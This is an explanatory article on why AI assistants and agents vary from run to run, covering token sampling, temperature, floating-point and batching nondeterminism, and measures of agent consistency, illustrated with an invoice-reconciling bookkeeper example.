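# Run-to-run variability in AI assistants and agents, and why it makes them hard to anticipate

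## What people need to be able to predict about an assistant

AI assistants built on language models do not always do the same thing when they get the same request. A run is one complete attempt at a request, from input to final result. Two runs of the same request can differ in wording, answer, actions, time and cost, which is called run-to-run variability. Similar differences appear when a user rewords a request or the provider changes the product. All of these differences matter to people who give work to an assistant and have to plan around what it will do.

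Suppose a bookkeeper at a small company asks an AI agent every Friday afternoon to reconcile a folder of invoices. The agent looks for the payment matching each invoice in a bank export, then produces a spreadsheet of mismatches with a short covering note. The bookkeeper has half an hour before the next payments go out. If she redoes the whole job, the agent has saved her no time, so she has to decide which lines to check based on what she expects the agent to have done.

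The bookkeeper is invented, but Anthropic offers this kind of service. *Schedule recurring tasks in Cowork* lists weekly reports and regularly processing files in a folder among the common uses of the company's agent product. On its *Claude Cowork* page, Anthropic invites customers to give the agent a folder of exports and budget files and come back to a spreadsheet with variances flagged and a note on what did not reconcile.

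### Model, token, agent and harness

A language model is a large mathematical function, fitted to a great deal of text, that takes in a passage and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The output is built one token at a time. Software usually picks each token partly by chance, which is one of several sources of variability.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. Software passes the model's output to a tool, such as a file reader or a spreadsheet program, feeds the tool's result back to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. A trajectory is the sequence of actions the agent takes in one run.

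The harness is the software around the model. According to Cloudflare, a company that hosts such software, a harness usually manages the standing instructions, the memory, the retrieved documents, the call to the model, the tools, and the points at which a person must approve an action. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. Anyone trying to predict what an agent will do must also consider both. The bookkeeper's agent can start behaving differently because someone edited its standing instructions, even though the model hasn't changed.

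### Interpredictability and the Basic Compact

The bookkeeper needs what research on human teams calls interpredictability, the ability of partners in shared work to predict one another's actions well enough to coordinate. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) looked at relay races, road traffic and football coaching, and argued that coordination depends on this ability. Partners need to predict which action comes next and to estimate reasonably well how long it will take, how much skill it needs and how difficult it is.

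Interpredictability rests on a usually tacit agreement that Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. People who enter it agree to sometimes relax their own short-term goals, repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and keep their actions reasonably predictable. Anyone who intends to drop out has to tell the others. For example, suppose Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car in his own. If Alice has agreed to this, she slows down, stays behind clusters of traffic, and avoids the short but complicated route. If they never confirmed the arrangement and Alice turns down a string of side streets, Bob may conclude that she is lost and stop following her.

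The compact also covers moments when a partner cannot stay predictable. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to expect the car to follow the usual rules. A partner who leaves the arrangement without such a signal causes problems, because everyone else carries on as if it still held.

Klein and colleagues point out that when partners share a routine, each can learn something from what the other doesn't do. If the agent's Friday spreadsheet flags every invoice without a matching payment, the bookkeeper knows that an unflagged invoice matched and can skip it. But if on some Fridays the agent ignores small differences, or stops with a dozen files unopened and doesn't say so in its note, a blank cell could mean "matched", "nearly matched" or "never opened", and she can't tell which from the spreadsheet.

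Klein and colleagues acknowledged that no existing or prospective automation could take part in the Basic Compact as fully as a person can. They also reported an objection from the computer scientist William Clancey, who preferred the word "assistant" because he held that true collaboration requires having projects of one's own. They kept the vocabulary of teamwork because they thought it would help designers avoid surprises. On that reading, the people who build and run the agent have the duty to make its behaviour foreseeable and to make it show when something has changed. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) takes the same approach to agents built on language models. It uses "common ground" to mean practical alignment about goals and likely outcomes, without suggesting that an agent understands as a person does.

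Klein and colleagues divided interpredictability for automation into three challenges. An agent has to act predictably and accept redirection, signal its status and intentions, and interpret the signals that people give. Poor signalling had already caused problems in aviation. In 1989 Earl Wiener reported that flight management systems, the most highly automated equipment in an airliner's cockpit, often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. A bookkeeper who finds forty flags this week, after six last week, has much the same questions. If a human colleague had raised the flags, she could partly answer them by imagining what she would have done in his place, but Klein and colleagues cautioned that people usually can't do this with machines.

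### When an agent adapts to its user

Klein and colleagues warned that making agents more adaptable also makes them less predictable. For example, an invoice agent with a memory might learn that the bookkeeper always accepts rounding differences, and stop flagging them. She may welcome that until a supplier begins to overcharge by a few pence on every line. The more a system adjusts to its operator, the more reluctant the operator may also be to adjust to the system, since its behaviour may have changed again by the time she does.

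The 2004 warning was reasoned but came without measurements, and some later evidence bears on it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) separates adaptive automation, in which the system changes how much of the task it takes over, from adaptable automation, in which a person makes that change. (The 2004 warning uses "adaptable" in nearly the opposite sense.) A 2021 review by Calhoun, which the committee cites, found that people generally had a lower workload, performed better and were more satisfied when they controlled the change themselves, although there were few studies. The committee attributes this to people being able to anticipate and prepare for a change they make themselves. However, a busy operator may have no time to make it.

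These studies examined how people divide work with older kinds of automation, so they apply only loosely to language-model agents. Still, they suggest that adaptation harms predictability most when the user neither chose it nor saw it happen. As a partial remedy, Klein and colleagues proposed explicit policies that software outside the agent enforces. If a policy lets the agent read the invoice folder but never write to it, the bookkeeper can be sure that the agent won't change anything in that folder, though its behaviour may still vary in other ways.

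### Four things to foresee, three comparisons

A user may want to predict an assistant's exact words, its result, the steps it takes, or the time and cost. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made similar distinctions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* when they tested agents on repeated runs. They scored outcome, trajectory and resource use separately because an agent can be consistent in one but not another.

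People least often need to predict an assistant's exact words. A bookkeeper who has an assistant prepare a spreadsheet each week hardly cares how the covering note begins. But if another program reads the spreadsheet, the import can break when a column called "Amount due" last week is called "Balance" this week.

Nearly everyone wants to predict the agent's result, which is easy to confuse with the agent's account of it. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight. The result is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the bookkeeper, it is whether the right invoices are flagged, regardless of what is written in the note.

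An agent's steps can matter even when the result looks fine. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that draws charts from a short description. Given the same input, it may write code to fetch the data from a hosted service on one run and generate the data from its own memory on another. Both runs produce a chart, but only the first uses data from an outside source. In the invoice case, one run might only read the files while another renames them, and the bookkeeper finds out when an auditor asks for the originals. Rabanser and colleagues add that a changing sequence of actions makes compliance audits harder and changes how an agent can fail.

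Finally, people need to be able to predict how long a task will take and what it will cost. An assistant that reconciles accounts in four minutes one Friday and fifty the next can miss the payment run even if every line is correct, and if the provider charges by the token, the bill varies too.

Any of these can vary between runs, wordings or versions. In the simplest case, someone starts the agent twice on the same folder with the same request. In the second, the request is reworded but keeps its meaning, as in Rabanser and colleagues' example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". In the third, the provider has changed the model or the harness since the last time.

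A researcher can hold two of these constant and vary the third, but the bookkeeper can't. Each Friday she has new invoices, perhaps a slightly different request, possibly an updated product, and a single run. If the flags look odd, she can't tell whether the cause was chance, her phrasing, an update or an unusual week for invoices. Bansal and colleagues expect this sort of confusion to leave users unsure whether the agent achieved their goal, whether it could do so again, whether it would use the same approach, and how to steer it. They describe variation as hindering the user's mental model, which is a person's working idea of what a system can do, how it behaves and when it fails.

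Some variation is welcome. People who ask for ten slogans want ten different ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that sets out the prediction of AI behaviour as a research field, gives the example of a marketing speech. The client hopes for original, even surprising text, but also wants assurance beforehand that the speech will follow the outline, offend nobody and persuade the audience. For such work, predicting whether the output will be acceptable makes more sense than predicting the output itself.

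### Determinism, consistency and predictability

A system that always did the same thing could still be hard to predict, because determinism, consistency and predictability are different properties. A system is deterministic if an identical input always gives an identical output. It is consistent to the extent that repeated runs agree in result, steps or cost, even if the wording differs. It is predictable to the extent that a given person can say beforehand what it will do, which depends on that person's knowledge as well as on the system.

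A system that follows a fixed rule can still be hard to predict, as a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, retold by Klein and colleagues, shows. A pilot enters a set of altitude limits for the descent into an airport. Air traffic control then changes the runway. When the pilot enters the new one, the flight computer deletes the altitude limits, as its designers intended. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who did notice at some point, 12 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

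A deterministic invoice agent could be just as hard to predict. Suppose it always skips invoices that were scanned sideways. Two runs on the same folder would produce identical spreadsheets, but the bookkeeper, who has never thought about scan angles, would still pay a supplier twice. Determinism also wouldn't help her much in predicting next Friday's results, because that folder will contain different invoices.

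A human colleague doing the job might word the covering email differently each time and go through the pile in whatever order it lies on his desk. But he always flags invoices without a purchase order, finishes by four, and asks about new suppliers. He is consistent where it matters, though not deterministic, so anyone who has worked with him for a month can predict what he will do on Friday. A temp who started that morning could not, because predicting his work also takes experience of how he does it.

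*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* formalises how a system's predictability depends on the power of whoever or whatever makes the prediction. A predictor with unlimited resources could predict a deterministic system perfectly, but such a predictor may not be achievable in practice. The paper also describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on the fog, so a passenger with a map or a weather forecast can tell when to stay at home. For two of the others no simple rule fits, so the passenger has no such guide. The paper recommends weighing predictability against quality, because a system that fails every time is perfectly predictable.

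Rabanser and colleagues and the review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how well a system's stated confidence matches its record. For example, an agent should succeed on about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it reports 80 per cent confidence. Rabanser and colleagues obtained these ratings by prompting each agent to rate itself after it had finished. Such a rating could help the bookkeeper choose what to check in the finished spreadsheet, but it comes too late to help her decide whether to hand over the folder, and it doesn't help her predict the agent's steps or the bill.

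How much predictability she needs depends on how much of the work she reviews. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable running unattended. The Friday reconciliation falls between these cases, since she reviews only part of it. If the agent's mistakes nearly always involve foreign-currency invoices, she can check those in five minutes and trust the other lines. If the same number of mistakes can fall anywhere in the spreadsheet, a spot check of ten lines will miss most of them, so she has to read everything or accept that some wrong payments will go out.

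## Why the same prompt gives different text

The wording of the bookkeeper's covering note varies from run to run mostly because software picks each token partly at random. Rounding errors on the provider's servers add a smaller amount of variation, which remains even when a user turns random selection off.

### Picking one token

Suppose the note so far reads "Three invoices". The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be positive or negative. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, notes that a vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. This example uses only three to keep the arithmetic short: "have" with a score of 2, "are" with 1 and "lack" with 0.

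A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ [exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + … + exp(sₙ / T)]

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, n is the size of the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential, so the highest-scoring token becomes even more likely.

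| Temperature | "have" (score 2) | "are" (score 1) | "lack" (score 0) | Chance that two runs pick the same token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 39% |

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1 to select a word, a step called sampling. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects "have", one between 0.67 and 0.91 selects "are", and anything higher selects "lack". The number comes from an algorithm that imitates chance, so anyone who restarts the algorithm from the same seed, or starting value, gets the same numbers.

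Many systems discard unlikely tokens before the draw. In top-p truncation, the software ranks the tokens from most to least likely and keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9, "have" and "are" together reach 0.91, so the software drops "lack" and rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. With a real vocabulary, this removes thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but would together occasionally put a strange word into the text. Two runs can still differ if more than one token remains.

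### How small differences add up

Most tokens in real text are far more certain than the one after "Three invoices". After "with kind", almost every run will continue with "regards". But in a long text, two runs can diverge at many points. If each of 200 tokens has a 1 per cent chance of differing, the chance that the two runs match exactly is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. For 1,000 tokens, it is about one in 23,000.

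The first difference between two runs also affects every later token, because the software adds each chosen token to the text and the model computes the next probabilities from the whole text so far. A run that has produced "Three invoices have" will probably continue with "no matching payment", while one that has produced "Three invoices are" might continue with "unmatched". From then on the two runs have different inputs, so even removing all chance from the later tokens wouldn't make their texts match again.

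Both sentences mean the same thing to the bookkeeper, however. The wording of two notes would almost always differ, but she would act on them in the same way. *Wrong and More Confident*, a 2026 study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, describes two correct answers with the same value but derivations that differed token by token. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) put the same 15 questions about bird flu to two models repeatedly and scored how close the replies were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.932 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.968.

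Similarity scores are only a rough guide to whether the answer stayed the same. "Pay this supplier" and "don't pay this supplier" are opposite instructions, but they are on the same topic and share most of their words. An early token can also determine which answer a run gives. If a reply opens with "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, the rest of each reply will tend to support its opening.

### Why providers sample at all

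A provider could avoid this randomness by always choosing the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Software also does this at temperature zero, because the formula would otherwise require dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal warn that greedy decoding can produce repetitive text.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that greedy decoding can also miss more probable texts because it considers only the next token. Suppose a sentence can open in two ways, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The first opening has many possible continuations, the most likely of which has a probability of 0.3, while the second has one with a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and produces a sentence with a probability of 0.18, missing one with a probability of 0.36. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation has no such bias, because it produces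 each whole text with the probability the model assigns it.

The case for sampling is even stronger for reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), a model decoding greedily or at a low temperature can keep returning to the same one or two lines of thought. A higher temperature makes it more likely to try something else, but doesn't correct the learning errors that cause the loops. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

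Some models do not let the user control the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models do not support the setting. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that contain a temperature or top-p value but ignore it. A developer who had set the temperature to zero for repeatability could therefore keep receiving normal-looking replies without noticing that the setting had stopped working.

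### Why temperature zero does not end the variation

Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so it would give the same text every time if the same input always produced the same scores. In practice, the scores can change slightly between runs.

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. If a machine could keep only three digits, adding 1,230 and 23.4 would give 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The rounding error depends on the order of addition. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ (a 1 followed by twenty zeros) and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the first step rounds away the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, so adding them in a different order can change the scores.

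A common explanation for the changing order is that graphics processors do many calculations in parallel and add the results in whatever order they finish. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how rounding affects model outputs, gives a version of this explanation. Horace He rejected it in September 2025 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, pointing out that a graphics processor can repeat the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and produce results identical to the last bit. The usual operations a model performs when generating text are repeatable in the same way. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same outputs.

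According to He's diagnosis, the set of requests that the server processes together changes between runs. A server groups requests from different users into a batch to use its processors efficiently. When the batch is large, each processor core can handle complete sums on its own. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and add the partial results at the end. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. No user can see or control this. If the bookkeeper sent the same request on a busy Friday afternoon and again late that night, the model might compute slightly different scores.

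Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a model whose weights anyone can download. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to software that keeps the order of addition the same whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions matched.

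### Near ties and reasoning models

Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change the chosen token only where the top two scores are almost equal. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured this in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They had the model compute the next token at 32,640 points in fixed texts, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The top choice changed at 62 points, or 0.19 per cent. At each of these points, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, so the leading token was at most about 5 per cent more likely than the runner-up. Repeating the one-at-a-time computation changed none of the top choices, which supports He's diagnosis.

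The rate depends heavily on how many digits the server keeps. In another comparison on the same model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 flips with bfloat16, a compact number format in wide use, and 45 with float16, which is somewhat more precise. They counted none with float32, which needs about twice the memory and computing. The bfloat16 figure is close to 1 per cent of tokens, the rate in the 200-token example above. They also found combinations of text length and batch size at which the scores did not change, so a developer could see perfect repeatability in tests at one length but not get it at another.

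Rare flips are enough to change many answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a model on school mathematics problems, processing each problem both alone and in a batch of 32. They found that without their remedial training, 53.8 per cent of the model's answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

Rounding errors are more likely to change the output of reasoning models, because these models write thousands of tokens before answering and their two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 server set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. In one case, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent under one set-up. Under another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent for "know".

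On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, which is equivalent to fewer than three problems. The variation in length is a bigger concern. For the same problem, the number of tokens had an average standard deviation of about 9,200, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning. For someone who pays by the token, rounding alone could make the bill for an identical request hard to predict. These were fairly small models, and Yuan and colleagues caution that much larger ones may behave differently.

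### Measurements on hosted models

Most people use models that run on a provider's servers, where they cannot inspect the batches or the number format. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such models vary. In February 2025, the researchers gave five models multiple-choice questions from eight tasks, including logic puzzles, college mathematics and professional accounting. They set the temperature to zero, turned off top-p truncation, fixed the seed, and ran each task ten times. On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points.

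They also counted the questions on which all ten runs agreed, first comparing the raw text and then only the option chosen. GPT-4o, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave these results:

| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same option in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Recognising a humorous edit of a name | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
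| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

On the first two tasks, the variation in wording mattered little to a human reader, though it could still break a program that expects a fixed format. The accounting questions are closer to the bookkeeper's work, and on a third of them at least one run chose a different option. A typical run got 74.5 per cent of these questions right, but only 57.8 per cent were right in all ten runs. Some of the disagreement may come from the hand-written rules that Atil and colleagues used to extract the chosen options, which could misread an unusual reply. They also found that agreement fell as outputs grew longer, which is expected if small differences accumulate.

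Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the variation because they had no access to the providers' servers. When they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, the variation disappeared. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that industry insiders had described mixing users' requests as perhaps essential to using computers efficiently, so providers have a financial reason to tolerate the variation.

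All five models date from 2024 or before, but later measurements gave similar results. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the share of distinct outputs among repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini was 0.24 at temperature zero and 0.99 at 0.7. Turning off sampling thus removes most, but not all, of the variation in text.

In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) expressed the variation that remains at temperature zero as an equivalent temperature. They asked hosted models each question 100 times at temperature zero, then looked for the temperature at which a model on a stable local computer varied about as much. The estimate for GPT-4.1-nano was 0.05 or 0.10, depending on the local model, and the estimates for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini were lower on average. Claude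 Sonnet 4 gave the same answer every time to each of 30 questions, so its estimate was zero. But Messina and Scotta cut every answer off at 32 tokens. The Feynman completions were identical for 102 tokens, so a 32-token test would have missed all their differences.

None of these studies shows how much a change in the text matters when a model is doing a piece of work rather than answering an exam question. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) came closer. Cui and Alexander asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to write programs that analyse 12 years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The programs had to combine the yearly files, identify reappointments, and estimate how the reappointment rate varies with the number of appointments. They worded the request as a manager might for a junior analyst, and ran each combination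 of model, prompt style and temperature ten times.

The ten runs did not always give the same results, even at temperature zero for the models that allowed it. Across the experiment, the estimated relationship varied in size and sometimes in direction. Most runs agreed with a human analyst that there was no statistically significant relationship, but a few could have led a reader to conclude otherwise. GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature setting only with its reasoning switched off, so its temperature-zero results don't show how it behaves in its usual reasoning mode.

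The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests that a few decisions mattered much more than the rest of the code. For example, runs differed in how they ordered records with the same date and in whether they kept records with missing values, because the request specified neither. Similarly, if a bookkeeper asks an assistant to reconcile invoices without saying whether a payment that is two pence short counts as a match, two runs may differ in a single line of code and flag different invoices.

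## How differences grow when a model acts in many steps

An agent acts on what it writes, so a small difference between two runs can change which files it opens, what it finds there and what it does next. When an assistant only writes a reply, the difference affects only that reply.

### How an early choice changes the rest of a run

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent is looking for the payment that matches a £1,200 invoice from Harlow & Sons. In one run it searches the bank export for "Harlow", finds a payment of £1,140 and notes a 5 per cent discount for prompt payment. In another it searches for "1,200" and finds a £1,200 payment to a different supplier. Both searches are sensible, and the model may have given them nearly equal probabilities. But the harness adds each search result to the text the model reads next, so the two runs then work from different information.

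Suppose the second run accepts the wrong payment as a match. It crosses that payment off its list, so when it reaches the other supplier's invoice, it finds no match and flags it as unpaid. One choice of search term has produced two wrong lines. If the agent also renames files or edits a ledger, the mistake stays in the folder after the run ends, and next Friday's run starts from it.

Runs that diverge can also end with the same result. If the agent checks at the end that every payment went to the supplier named on the invoice, it may find the wrong match, correct it and produce the same spreadsheet as the first run. The steps, time and cost would still differ.

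An agent's surroundings vary too. A web search can return different pages on different days, a site may fail to load, and a request for "this week's invoices" depends on the date. Even a program that always works the same way can look different depending on when the agent looks at it. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Speedrun*, timed agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Such agents usually receive a screenshot two or three seconds after each action, which gives the program time to respond. When the researchers cut the delay to a few thousandths of a second, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window and got a screenshot taken before the window appeared. It requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, and that one showed the window. The agent took 99.0 seconds per task on average with the shorter delay, compared with 89.5 with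 the usual one.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers measure success over repeated runs in two ways. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent several times, test each result and keep one that works. pass^k is closer to what the bookkeeper needs, because she uses whatever the agent gives her each time.

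If an agent has a probability p of succeeding at a task and its runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. In practice, nobody knows p. Researchers know only that c of n runs succeeded, so they work out what would happen if they picked k of those runs at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose three of five runs succeed and k is 2. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, both runs succeed in three and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36, which overestimates pass^2 on average. Researchers calculate these figures for each task and average them over tasks.

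An average success rate can hide large differences in pass^k. All three agents in this table succeed in 90 per cent of runs:

| Agent's success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | nearly 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | nearly 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

These figures describe eight runs of the same task, but the bookkeeper has a new folder each Friday. If the folders are a random mix of the tasks in the table, her chance of eight good Fridays in a row is 0.9 to the power of 8, or 43 per cent, whichever agent she uses. But only the third agent always fails on the same tasks, so with that agent she could learn which tasks to do herself.

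Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all k runs, in 2024 with tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, notes that GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 60 per cent on tau-bench in a single run but only 25 per cent on pass^8. If its chance of success had been 60 per cent on every task, pass^8 would have been below 2 per cent, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time.

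Calculating pass^k for any k above 1 requires at least k runs of each task, and many published results are based on only one. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on planning problems such as routing and scheduling, and ran 13 of the combinations only once. A single run can also rank models in the wrong order. Mehta had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, then repeatedly drew one run per question at random. In 29 per cent of the draws, the models' ranking differed from the one based on all ten runs.

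### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the live web, read files or run code. In tau-bench, an agent works in an isolated simulation, where it handles requests such as changing a flight booking and succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

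Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which leaves rounding errors and changes in the agent's surroundings as the main sources of variation. The reasoning models had no temperature setting and ran on their providers' defaults, so sampling may also have contributed to the variation in their results.

To score how consistently an agent succeeds or fails, the study uses this formula:

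outcome consistency = [(2p₁ − 1)² + (2p₂ − 1)² + … + (2pₘ − 1)²] ÷ m

Here m is the number of tasks and each p is the share of runs that succeeded on one task. With five runs, a task can contribute only a few values:

| Successful runs out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

An agent that succeeds half the time on every task is as inconsistent as possible, and over very many runs it would score 0. With five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because chance alone sometimes gives it the same result in four or five of them, so an agent that scores 0.2 is no more consistent than a coin toss. An earlier preprint of the study contained a mistake in this calculation, so scores quoted from it may not match the version published at the ICML conference in 2026.

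Outcome consistency was low to modest for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Agents that solved a task on one run often failed it on another, so the share of tasks solved at least once in k runs (pass@k) was well above the share solved in all k runs (pass^k).

Rabanser and colleagues compared the agents' steps in two ways. They counted how often each run used each type of action, and they compared the order by counting how many actions they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one run's sequence into another's. The runs were much more alike in their mix of actions than in the order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". In the invoice case, one run might open all forty invoices and then search for forty payments, while another deals with each invoice in turn. The bookkeeper may never notice the difference if both runs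 finish, but if both stop halfway, she will have twenty finished lines from the second run and none from the first.

Costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA, where the content of web pages affects how many steps an agent needs. For most models, costs were less predictable on harder questions. Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on those questions, which suggests that they increase their effort as difficulty rises. A difficult job is therefore likely to cost more and be harder to budget for.

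Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a web summary of the study, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, and concludes that making models bigger won't be enough to make them reliable. The formula may be another reason, because an agent that fails a task all five times gets a perfect consistency score on it, so a weak model can score well by failing every time. Rabanser and colleagues suspect this effect is why some models became more consistent as the questions got harder.

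The paper notes that its two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that it used a single harness for each, so a different harness could give different results. It also notes that some agents may need a temperature above zero to reach their best accuracy, in which case the study could overestimate how reliable they would be in use.

### Where runs part ways

Mehta studied the point at which runs start to differ. The agent could search a fixed collection of texts by title, fetch a text, or give its final answer, and each question required facts from more than one text. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and Mehta counted the different sequences of actions in each set of ten runs.

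| Model | Average number of different sequences | Correct on questions with one or two sequences | Correct on questions with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 86% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 87% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82% | 65% |

Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4 to 6 per cent for Claude and GPT-5. According to Mehta, the first search largely determines the path a run takes. Llama got 72 per cent of the questions right when its runs diverged early and 86 per cent when they diverged later.

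Agents were more often wrong on questions where their runs took many different paths. Much of this link comes from difficulty, since a hard question can make runs both diverge and fail. When Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link remained fairly strong for Gemini, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude. Mehta attributes the Claude result to the model being right so consistently that there was little variation left to analyse.

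Disagreement between runs still predicted wrong answers better than the confidence ratings the agents gave after finishing. Mehta scored both on how well they separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, disagreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74, while the confidence ratings scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. Of the questions Claude got wrong, 61 per cent were ones on which its runs had followed only one or two paths. (Some of these answers were right but worded differently from the answer key.)

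Mehta also gave the four models 50 software-repair tasks, running each task five times. Runs had averaged four or five steps on the questions, but on the repairs the average ranged from about 10 steps for GPT-5 to 82 for Gemini. The number of steps also varied more between runs of the same task, even though Mehta used a lower temperature for the repairs. For Claude, the most consistent model, the standard deviation rose from 8 to 18 per cent of the mean, and for Llama, the least consistent, from 22 to 69 per cent. The questions and repairs differ in more than length, but the result fits the idea that longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge.

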